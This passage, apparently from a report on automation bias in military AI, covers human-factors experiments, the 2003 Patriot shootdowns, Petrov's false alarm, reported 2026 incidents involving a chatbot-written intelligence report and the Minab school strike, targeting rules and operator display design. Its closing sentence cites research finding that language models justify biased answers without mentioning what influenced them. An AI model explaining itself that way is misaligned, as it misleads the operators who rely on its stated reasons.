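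In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People who could use it got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 79.8% of the time. Many of them would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway, so the 14-point drop in accuracy, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better measure of the chatbot's influence. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

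The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle.

| Measure | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Consulted the chatbot when it was available | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed it when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |

Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles but no more likely to consult the chatbot or to follow its mistakes. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion article about military AI, instead reports that the time limit roughly tripled the odds of following a faulty AI rather than overriding it.

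That number comes from a pooled analysis of all the experiments, which compared people who followed a wrong answer only with people who overrode it and solved the puzzle. The time limit cut the share of successful overrides by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%, but about 8 of those points went to people who resisted the chatbot and still got the puzzle wrong. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer. The estimate is also very imprecise, with an odds ratio of 3.19 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88. Time pressure seems to have made people much less likely to correct the chatbot, and perhaps slightly more likely to follow it.

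In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants overrode wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. An operator has a far stronger incentive to be right than a small payment, but seldom finds out so quickly whether a label was correct.

Other experiments give mixed results. Rice and Keller (2009) found that people searching images for a target agreed with an aid more often when they had less time. The flight-simulator volunteers described above caught fewer of the automation's failures when they had other work. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) reported that sleep-deprived people checked an aid's diagnoses more carefully than rested people did, but did worse when the aid failed and they had to take over. The sleep-deprived people may have known that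 they were tired and made an extra effort, which would be harder to keep up for a week at sea.

The evidence is therefore strongest for competing tasks, which affect reliance mainly by making people check the aid less. Experiments that frighten people and then give them wrong advice from an aid are hard to find. The police officers who faced return fire acted more on their expectations than on what they saw. A "hostile" label might therefore be especially persuasive to someone who already feared an attack, but nobody appears to have tested this.

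### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft in the first two weeks of the Iraq war, killing three airmen. On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's emissions. The battery's crew queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and got no answer. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no data link to their battalion headquarters. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

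Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its investigation in 2004. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad because they covered weapons from around the world rather than just those Iraq was likely to have. A descending Tornado met those criteria. Investigators thought a power failure had probably disabled the aircraft's IFF set. They also found that the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

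A day later, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery after cockpit equipment warned of a hostile missile radar. The strike damaged the battery's radar but hurt nobody.

On 2 April another Patriot unit's display showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, possibly because several Patriot radars were interfering with one another. Scharre (2018) recounts in *Army of None* that the unit had kept its launchers on standby as a precaution. Someone then ordered the crew to make them ready. The system was still set to fire automatically, so it launched two missiles as soon as the launchers became available. The missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

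According to Breaking Defense, these were two of Patriot's 11 launches in the war. The other nine were at real missiles, so a crew that trusted the system every time it identified a missile would have been right in nine of the 11 launches. That record would have seemed to justify their trust, even though thousands of friendly aircraft were flying overhead.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years when he wrote about the shootdowns in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). He argues that automation had turned the crews from controllers into monitors, a job people do badly, and that the Army had not trained them for it. Their drills had set responses, which gave them little sense of when the software was likely to be wrong. He concludes that Patriot becomes "a de facto fully automated system" under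 an inadequately trained crew. On this view, the crew's authority to refuse an engagement gives little protection because they lack the knowledge to use it.

In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) puts more weight on how the Army bought its software. He traces the malfunction to a disconnect between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its code, and argues that a better organisational culture in the Army would not have prevented it. He doesn't deny that people also made mistakes. Ding mainly explains why the software was wrong, while Hawley mainly explains why nobody stopped it, so the two accounts are compatible.

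Whether the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado showed automation bias depends on what they could have checked. They had no second sensor, no data link and no IFF reply, so they had hardly any evidence against the system's label. Their one useful check was to wait, but if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting might have killed them, and they had been taught which risk to take. Blaming the operators' bias leaves out the people who set that policy. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) makes a similar, broader argument about air-defence systems, in which operators can keep formal control without the time or understanding to exercise it.

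### Disbelieving the machine

Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes shooting as a case of relying too little on the aid. In their reading, Aegis correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of their own wrong judgement.

The record only partly supports them. The crew did discount a correct civil IFF reply, but the misattributed military reply had come through the same equipment, so they had no clear identification from it to reject. If Dotterway was right about the track numbers, the captain believed accurate data about the wrong aircraft. The crew's mistake is better described as poor use of correct data than as distrust of the system.

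Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of someone who was right to disbelieve a machine. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker that used satellites to watch for American missile launches. As *Army of None* recounts in its opening, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and the Soviet Union was on alert for retaliation. The computer reported one missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rockets.

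Petrov later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, knew the satellite system was new and flawed, and had no confirmation of the launches from ground radar. He also admitted that he had not been sure.

Bayes' rule shows why the number of missiles mattered. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given night was one in 10,000, and the system would detect 99% of attacks and raise a false alarm on one quiet night in 1,000. An alarm would then have a 9% chance of being real. If only one real attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, the chance falls to about 0.4%. These figures are invented, but they show how an operator can have good grounds to reject an alarm from a fairly reliable system.

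Petrov knew the system's weaknesses, had a reason for doubt that did not come from the system, and had some minutes in which radar might settle the matter. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute, and the aircraft's silent IFF seemed to confirm the alarm. Doubting every alarm would not have served the Patriot units well either, since nine of their 11 launches were at real missiles. If the five missiles in 1983 had been real, Petrov's decision, made for the same reasons, would now be a standard example of algorithm aversion.

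## Errors that enter before the operator looks

Petrov knew what his satellites measured, and he could wait for a radar to confirm it. Someone who approves a boarding or an air strike often has neither advantage. They read a report or a target list that several people and programs have already worked on, and an early mistake in it may by then look like a fact. Two such mistakes became public in 2026. One nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, and the other contributed to a missile strike on a school in Iran.

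### How a doubtful finding becomes a firm one

Several people handle raw intelligence before a commander sees it. A collector intercepts a message or photographs a site, an analyst judges what it means, and someone else merges that judgement with others in a summary or a database. Each step removes detail, because no commander could read every intercept, and doubts are easily lost in the process.

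Suppose an analyst concludes that a ship is carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The conclusion depends on three judgements: that an entry on the cargo manifest refers to a certain kind of equipment, that the equipment suits nuclear work, and that the buyer wants it for a weapon. If the analyst is 80% sure of each one, assuming the earlier ones are right, the conclusion has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If the database has a field for cargo but not for probability, the next reader will see the conclusion without knowing how uncertain it is.

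A report's format can make it more persuasive than its evidence justifies. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for US intelligence analysis, requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from judgement. Readers therefore have some reason to take a standard layout as a sign that an analyst has done this work, but a chatbot can produce the same layout in seconds without doing any of it.

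The approving officer may also no longer have the information needed to object. A football pitch is visible in a satellite photograph, but an officer who sees only coordinates and the words "naval facility" may need time, or access to another computer system, to find the photograph.

### Stale, misclassified or invented

Errors in a report differ in how they arise, and a check that exposes one kind may miss another.

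| Error | What went wrong | What the approver sees | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale data | The statement was true once, but the site has changed | A firm label, perhaps confirmed several times in the past | The date of the evidence, or a new image |
| Misclassification | The data are current, but a person or program gave them the wrong label | A label, sometimes with a confidence score | The original image or track, or another sensor |
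| Invented text | A language model wrote a claim that its sources don't support | A fluent sentence, perhaps with a reference | The source itself |

The Patriot software that labelled a British Tornado as a missile made a misclassification, which a short wait would probably have corrected.

Target labels become less accurate the longer they go unchecked. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that one military site in 1,000 becomes civilian each year. After ten years without a check, a list of 1,000 targets would include about ten civilian sites. Checking every site once a year would keep the number at one or below. A confidence score recorded with the original label doesn't protect against this error, because the analyst may have been right to be 99% confident at the time and the site may have changed since.

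Measuring how often a language model invents things is harder than measuring how often a classifier picks the wrong label. A classifier chooses from a fixed list, so testers can count how often each label is wrong. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, given the text so far. Its possible errors can't all be listed in advance, and its error rate on one kind of question is a poor predictor of its error rate on another. Developers can connect the model to a search tool that supplies relevant documents, which usually makes its answers more accurate but doesn't guarantee that each sentence follows from the documents.

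American intelligence agencies adopted generative AI knowing some of this. Fortune (2024) reported that officials feared being overwhelmed by the growth of sensor data but were also acutely aware that the technology was young. It also reported that a contractor, Rhombus Power, had used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with "80% certainty". One correct forecast can't show that the 80% was well founded. A buyer would need to check that about four in five of many such forecasts came true.

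### The report about a Chinese ship

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays a CNN story, published on 18 September, about an analyst at US Special Operations Command. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the analyst asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship in the Middle East and gave it intelligence from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts from government databases and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

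The analyst did not catch the mistake, and used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report before sending it out. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report was formatted like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate. Boarding teams were getting ready and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding.

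This account relies on four anonymous sources. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, where it was going, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. US Central Command did not immediately answer AFP, whose report The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source called the intelligence report "entirely false", but outsiders can't check this without knowing the cargo.

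It is also unclear what kind of error the chatbot made. Press accounts call it a hallucination, meaning a plausible falsehood produced by an AI system. But if one of the intercepts or public sources had already described the cargo wrongly, the chatbot may have repeated an error rather than invented one. The remedy would then be different, because checking the claim against its source would not have revealed the error.

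The formatting probably did as much harm as the wrong answer. If the chatbot's answer had been pasted into an email, someone might have asked where it came from. In the standard layout, recipients had no visible reason to treat it differently from a report an analyst had built from the evidence.

Nobody has explained publicly why officials took a second look. If they did because boarding a Chinese ship could start a conflict, the same check might not happen for a less dramatic operation. One of CNN's sources said this was not an isolated case. One near miss can't show how common such errors are, because errors that nobody catches don't become near misses.

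Officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under inconsistent instructions, and that no single set of rules governs how to verify AI-generated information before commanders act on it. Veteran intelligence officials said that AI increases the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it more readily. These are officials' accounts rather than measurements, but the pressure to publish quickly would matter even if every analyst were sceptical, because checking a claim against its sources can take longer than generating it.

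### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The fullest account, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children.

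Other counts differ. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, gives 168 civilians. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) gives 168 students and 14 teachers, or 182 people. Somebody may have misread the figure 168, since it is the total in the first count and the number of students in the second.

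The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2016 or 2017 it had its own entrance and a wall separating it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls beside a football pitch. Its classification in the main US military intelligence database did not change. An American analyst recorded the alterations in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to that database, so the people drawing up targets seven years later still relied on the old classification.

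The target list reached the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting platform, with the old label attached. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the Minab site then "emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets", which does not make clear whether software or people recommended it. The military's records listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility before anyone entered it in Maven, so the software did not mistake a school for a base. But it may have ranked the site highly, or helped move it through the process faster than staff could question it.

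Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post article, reports that the US military used Anthropic's chatbot to determine about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It does not specify what "determine" involved or whether the school was among those targets.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. According to the Los Angeles Times, Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the data in the system or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software caused the mistake.

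Both claims could be true. If Maven had no function for finding stale intelligence, the lack of an alert about the school meant nothing, but staff who believed it had one would have been reassured. This resembles automation bias, except that Maven may never have been meant to raise such an alert. The officials and the company each have an interest in where the blame falls, and neither has published evidence that would settle the question.

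By then the Pentagon had also cut its civilian harm mitigation teams, which map where civilians live and work near a target, by roughly 90%. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and no team member reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials did not know whether a reviewer would have raised the alarm. The 2018 image suggests that one might have, after checking a recent picture as well as the database.

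The Decoder reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, believes a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. On this account, the military was already short of people who knew how to check a target when it adopted software that made checking look unnecessary.

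The Trump administration at first blamed Iran for the strike. Weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. A White House spokeswoman said the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, had achieved nothing for human rights.

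The Pentagon had still not released its own findings in late November, according to Lebanon 24's *تقرير أميركي*, which summarizes an Atlantic article. For months, officials had described the report as nearly complete, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that senior officials intended to hold it until after the elections. The detailed account of what went wrong therefore comes from anonymous officials, and the final report may change it.

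Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Outsiders can't judge how well they work without knowing how many bad targets they missed and how many good ones they flagged. The functions also can't find a note in a system that Maven isn't connected to, which is where the 2019 warning was.

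### Lavender and the 20-second review

At Minab, the approvers lacked a fact that someone else had recorded. Reports about the Israeli system Lavender raise the separate worry that officers approved targets without looking for any facts.

For *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described Lavender as a machine-learning program that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 of them. One officer recalled handling dozens of targets a day and spending about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the target was a man.

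The officers said the army had approved this use after staff checked several hundred of Lavender's choices by hand and found about 90% correct. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people on the list were not militants. A sample of 300 would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the number could be between about 2,400 and 5,000, even if the sample was representative and the checkers made no mistakes. Confirming that the target was male would remove wrongly marked women from the list but no wrongly marked men.

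Reviewing 60 targets at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes. An officer with other work may still have felt rushed, but a shift is long enough to spend more time on each of 60 people. If the account is accurate, the reviews were short more because of what commanders asked for than because of a physical limit on human speed.

The Israeli military rejected much of this in a statement the Guardian published in April 2024. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people forces could attack, and that military rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

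Later reporting suggests that human checks of Lavender's predictions varied between units and over time. Elizabeth Dwoskin reported in the Washington Post in December 2024 that the military had originally required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction, that it cut this to one during the war, and that some understaffed squads confirmed nothing, according to a soldier. The 20-second check also covered only the person's identity. Choosing the house, selecting the weapon and setting the acceptable harm to civilians were separate steps, although a mistaken identity would carry through all of them.

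The military's statement and the officers' accounts conflict over what Lavender is, but they conflict less over the review than they seem to, because the military described what its rules required and the officers described what they did. Logs of how long each review took and how many targets reviewers rejected could show how far practice departed from the rules, but the military has not published any.

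### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, about one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't measure how long anyone had to review a target, because planners can prepare targets weeks or years earlier and many people share the work. For 1,000 targets, the average review time depends on how many reviewers there are and how long they work. The staffing figures below are invented.

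| Arrangement | Average time per target |
|---|---|
| 50 analysts each work 40 hours before the war | 2 hours |
| 20 analysts each work 12 hours on the day | 14 minutes |
| One commander works 12 hours and approves every target | 43 seconds |

One operation could include all three. A commander's 43 seconds may be enough if an analyst has just spent two hours on the target and reports any doubts, but they give little protection if the analyst only confirmed that the coordinates matched the database. At Minab, five minutes with a recent satellite image might have revealed the error that two hours of checking against the database would have missed.

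The Pentagon maintains that a human is always "in the loop" for critical operational decisions. That could be true for any row of the table, whether or not the person could see the evidence, had the authority to delay the strike, or ever rejected anything.

There is a serious case for speed. The planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and any launcher destroyed on the first day couldn't fire on the second. Some targets, such as mobile launchers, move within minutes, so the data may be out of date by the time a slow check is finished. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reproduces revised targeting doctrine that Bloomberg reviewed. In the doctrine, US planners argue that future warfare and rivals' advances in AI may force the military to adopt fully autonomous systems. They also expect AI to help verify data by quickly comparing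 it across several platforms.

Software could reduce the work some checks require. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated comparison with public websites such as Google Maps might flag anomalies for people to review. Suppose two of 1,000 targets are really civilian sites, and such a check flags 90% of civilian sites and wrongly flags 5% of the others, producing about 52 flags. If each took half an hour to investigate, ten analysts could finish in under three hours, a small delay for fixed targets chosen in advance.

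Whether this happens depends on how a command uses the time software saves. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's review. The same people said that the schedule was compressed and that the list included an unverified school, so the saved time apparently did not go into verification. A faster campaign also strikes more targets, so the same low error rate causes more deaths. The Pentagon counted 13,000 targets struck in the first weeks, and an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean 13 wrong sites.

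The need for speed is also a weaker argument for automation with some targets than with others. An incoming missile leaves only seconds to respond, and the crew may die if the response isn't automated. A building that has stood in the same place for a decade will still be there hours later. The school at Minab was a target of this kind, and it was urgent only because of the wish to strike everything at once.

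### What the rules require of an approver

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing. Senior officials must approve many weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action, first before development and again before use.

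The directive sets no minimum review time and does not specify what evidence a person must see. It applies to weapon systems, including those whose own software finds or ranks targets for an operator. Its coverage of separate planning software such as Maven is doubtful, and it does not cover a chatbot that helps an analyst write a report. Full compliance would probably not have prevented either of the 2026 errors.

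The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, is broader. Endorsing states commit to training the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. They also commit to making its data sources and methods auditable by their own defence personnel, and to having senior officials oversee the uses with the gravest consequences. These commitments are much more relevant to the problems at Minab and aboard the aircraft sent towards the Chinese ship, but they are not legally binding.

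In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. The doctrine envisages a shift from systems in which a person initiates each action to ones in which AI initiates actions and a person monitors them. It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It acknowledges that such systems need clear ethical guidelines but does not supply any.

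In June President Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. Officials were still reviewing the 2023 directive when the deadline fell in September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian summary of the Washington Post's reporting. Congress has also been working on rules, and a Senate panel approved some over the summer (Arms Control Association 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

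In early September, diplomats met in Geneva to negotiate a UN text on lethal autonomous weapons. According to the Washington Post's sources, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on the last day removing provisions, including one requiring a person to verify AI-identified targets before an attack. The talks were due to resume in November. Even the deleted provision would not have specified what counts as verification, and the staff who passed the Minab site through Maven may well have believed that someone had verified it.

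The Pentagon has a stricter rule for software. Guidance that took effect on 8 September requires developers to treat code written by AI as "unverified input", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change that affects security or safety, and teams must record which models and versions they used. A similar rule for intelligence would have required the analyst's report on the Chinese ship to include its provenance, a record of where its claims came from and what had been done to them. Commanders would then have known, before they sent up the aircraft, that a chatbot had identified the cargo.

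## Designing displays, advice and alerts for operators under load

Many features that help people catch errors also take time or attention. A line saying that a chatbot identified a ship's cargo would take a commander a second or two to read, which hardly matters when a boarding takes hours to prepare. An operator watching an aircraft approach has much less time, and a warning, an explanation or a request to confirm can each use up seconds that the operator needs for the aircraft.

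### The display the US Navy built after Vincennes

TADMUS, the Navy research programme that followed the Vincennes shootdown, built a prototype display for a warship's captain and its tactical action officer, who directs the ship's sensors and weapons on the captain's behalf. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the design and its test with naval crews.

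The researchers first watched experienced crews work through simulated missions on the Navy's existing displays. Even without the danger of real combat, the crews mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, confused climbing tracks with descending ones, and attached past events to the wrong track. Some kept their first assessment of a track through a whole scenario, regardless of what they learned later.

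The prototype had several panels, each meant to prevent some of these errors:

- A side view plotted the selected track's height against its distance from the ship and replayed its past movements. The crew could see a climb without having to remember an earlier reading. The panel also drew the reach of the track's likely weapons and of the ship's own.
- A row of bars marked the earliest and latest points at which each planned action, such as a radio warning, would still be useful, and showed which actions the crew had already taken.
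- An evidence panel listed what counted for and against the current label, along with the assumptions someone had to make to accept it.
- A priority list ranked the tracks that needed attention.

The list of assumptions was the most unusual feature. To call a track a threat, a crew might have to assume that it carried a weapon. The crew could then ask a friendly aircraft to go and look. For an F-14 from Bandar Abbas, one assumption would have been that Iran had equipped it to attack ships.

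Eight expert crews each ran four crowded peacekeeping scenarios, two with the prototype beside their usual displays and two without it. With the prototype, the crews identified more of the tracks that a panel of five experts considered critical early and midway through a scenario, though not at the end. They were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats.

These gains are in hits, and Morrison and colleagues don't report how often crews treated harmless tracks as threats. The display may therefore have made crews better at telling threats from harmless tracks, or only readier to see a threat. Crews with the prototype did not warn more tracks or point missile radar at more of them, which is evidence against the second explanation. The officers also rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but the test did not show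 that the display would stop a crew from shooting down an airliner.

Crews with the prototype also exchanged less sensor data by voice, presumably because they could read it themselves. This difference only just reached statistical significance, and the calculation seems to treat eight crews as 16 independent cases. The test compared the whole display with no display, so it can't show which panels helped. The designers dropped one panel, which compared a track with typical threats, because the officers disliked it and did not use it as intended. *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1998), a later account of the experiment, concludes that significant work remained on how to design such systems and train their users.

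### Evidence or a recommendation

The TADMUS designers mostly chose to show officers evidence rather than tell them what to do. In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison call the first approach a status display and the second a command display. They argue that an officer who receives the instruction "engage" has to work out the reasons for it before he can judge it. Officers who tried early versions also said they wanted the raw data when deciding whether to fire.

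Experiments with imperfect aids support this choice. Crocoll and Coury (1990) had people identify aircraft with the help of status information, a recommendation or both. The type of help made little difference when it was accurate, but wrong recommendations did more damage than wrong status information. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly simulated approaches with ice on the wing or the tail, which call for opposite responses. Status and command displays both helped when they were accurate, but pilots did worse with inaccurate displays than with no aid, and the loss was larger with commands.

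Operators need time to read evidence. Collision-avoidance equipment in airliners just tells pilots to climb or descend, because they may have only seconds left and the crew of the other aircraft needs to do the opposite. A ship's crew defending against a missile it has already identified is in a similar position. Evidence is more useful to a crew that doesn't yet know what it is looking at.

Instead of advising whether to fire, an aid could also propose the next check, such as asking another ship what height it has for the track. If that advice is poor, the crew loses a few seconds, whereas poor advice to engage could kill a planeload of people.

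### Advice before or after the operator's own judgement

An operator who sees the aid's label first may let it influence how they read the sensor data, and so repeat its mistakes. An operator who makes the same errors as the aid adds little to it, as in the earlier example of two observers. The two readings are more independent if the operator answers before seeing the label.

Giving an answer before seeing the AI's advice can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI aid. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Answering first doesn't seem to have made them better at telling good advice from bad.

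Whether operators should answer before or after seeing the aid's advice depends partly on which of the two is more accurate. A rested operator with a sensor that the aid lacks should probably answer first, but an exhausted operator who does so might commit to a bad answer and then defend it.

A crew can avoid some of this trade-off by having one operator read the track from the sensor data with the aid's label hidden, while another sees the label. A third person would then compare the two readings. This takes no extra time, but it needs another trained operator and only works if nobody calls out the label over the voice circuit.

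### Graded alarms

A yes-or-no alarm gives the same signal for a track that barely crosses the threshold as for one that is almost certainly hostile, but a graded alarm can distinguish them. Suppose the designer of the warship's aid adds a second, stricter threshold where it minimises total errors, and shows tracks above it in red and the rest of the alarms in amber. Over the same month of 1,000 tracks, the alarms would divide as follows.

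| Alarm | Hostile tracks | Harmless tracks | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| Red | 6.0 | 1.2 | 84% |
| Amber | 3.5 | 48.3 | 7% |

The aid is no more accurate than before, but the crew now knows which seven or so alarms to deal with immediately. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) proposed alarms of this kind and found they could help people divide their attention between two tasks.

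About 14 in 15 alarms in the amber row are false, so the crew will learn to ignore them, even though they include more than a third of the attackers. A graded alarm helps only if amber leads to a quick check that the crew will actually do, such as a ten-second look at the track's height and course. Extra grades also add little if people don't use them, as happened in Bartlett and McCarley's dot experiments.

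### Live confidence figures

An aid can also display its current confidence, which should help when its accuracy changes with the conditions. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this on 30 instructor pilots in a motion simulator. Each flew 28 approaches with a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence continually updated. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and judged the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

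That last result may not carry over to air defence. A pilot who responds wrongly to ice can feel the aircraft get worse and try the opposite, but a crew that has fired a missile usually can't take it back.

People may also ignore a confidence display, even when they have good reason to look at it. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, had people use a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes, either automatically or by eye. When the weather turned bad, the picture became murky, the sound changed, and an indicator showed that the automatic inspection had become much less reliable. People who had only this indicator kept using the automatic inspection, although they would have done better by eye. Other groups also received a prompt when they seemed to be relying too much on the automatic inspection. Those who got a spoken-style message had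 significantly higher sensitivity in the bad weather, but the differences in overall accuracy were not significant.

To time a prompt well, the software needs an estimate of whether the person would do better alone. The experimenters could get this from repeated trials, but a ship at sea has no comparable record of how well its operator identifies hostile aircraft in fog.

A confidence figure can't make up for a weak aid either. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* tested a display that gave the probability of dangerous weather along a flight path. Compared with having no tool, a highly accurate tool cut squared forecasting error by 41% (a Brier skill score of 0.41), but one about as good as present weather forecasts cut it by only 7%. Users' own estimates remained less well calibrated than the tool's.

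Showing people information about a system's reliability may in some cases simply make them rely on it more, as happened in a study of mobile devices by Mayer and colleagues, *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference*.

The figure may also mean something different from what the operator thinks. Suppose developers train and test an aid on equal numbers of hostile and harmless tracks, and nine in ten of the tracks it marks "90% hostile" are hostile. A hostile track is then nine times as likely as a harmless one to get that mark. In a strait where one track in 100 is hostile, the mark raises the odds that a track is hostile from 1 to 99 to 9 to 99, or about an 8% chance, though the display still reads 90%. The designer can correct the figure for the local base rate, but someone has to estimate that rate. Until somebody has checked the figures against real outcomes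 in the same waters, a few broad bands would reflect the uncertainty better than a percentage.

### Explanations

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help operators notice when an aid is wrong, though many designers expect them to. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, found that explanations could reinforce misplaced trust if they were too technical, too demanding or too simple, especially among less experienced people. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021), explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was correct.

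Explanations seem to work better when they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's route much less work than solving the maze. When checking was still hard work, people tended to accept the answer without checking it.

"Hostile because it is descending" is a useful explanation if the height plot is next to it, since the operator can see at once whether the line goes down. "Matches hostile profile, 0.87" gives the operator nothing to check. A paragraph from a language model may be worse, because it could seem sensible without telling the operator why the label appeared. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) found that models deliberately biased towards particular answers justified those answers without mentioning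 what had influenced them.

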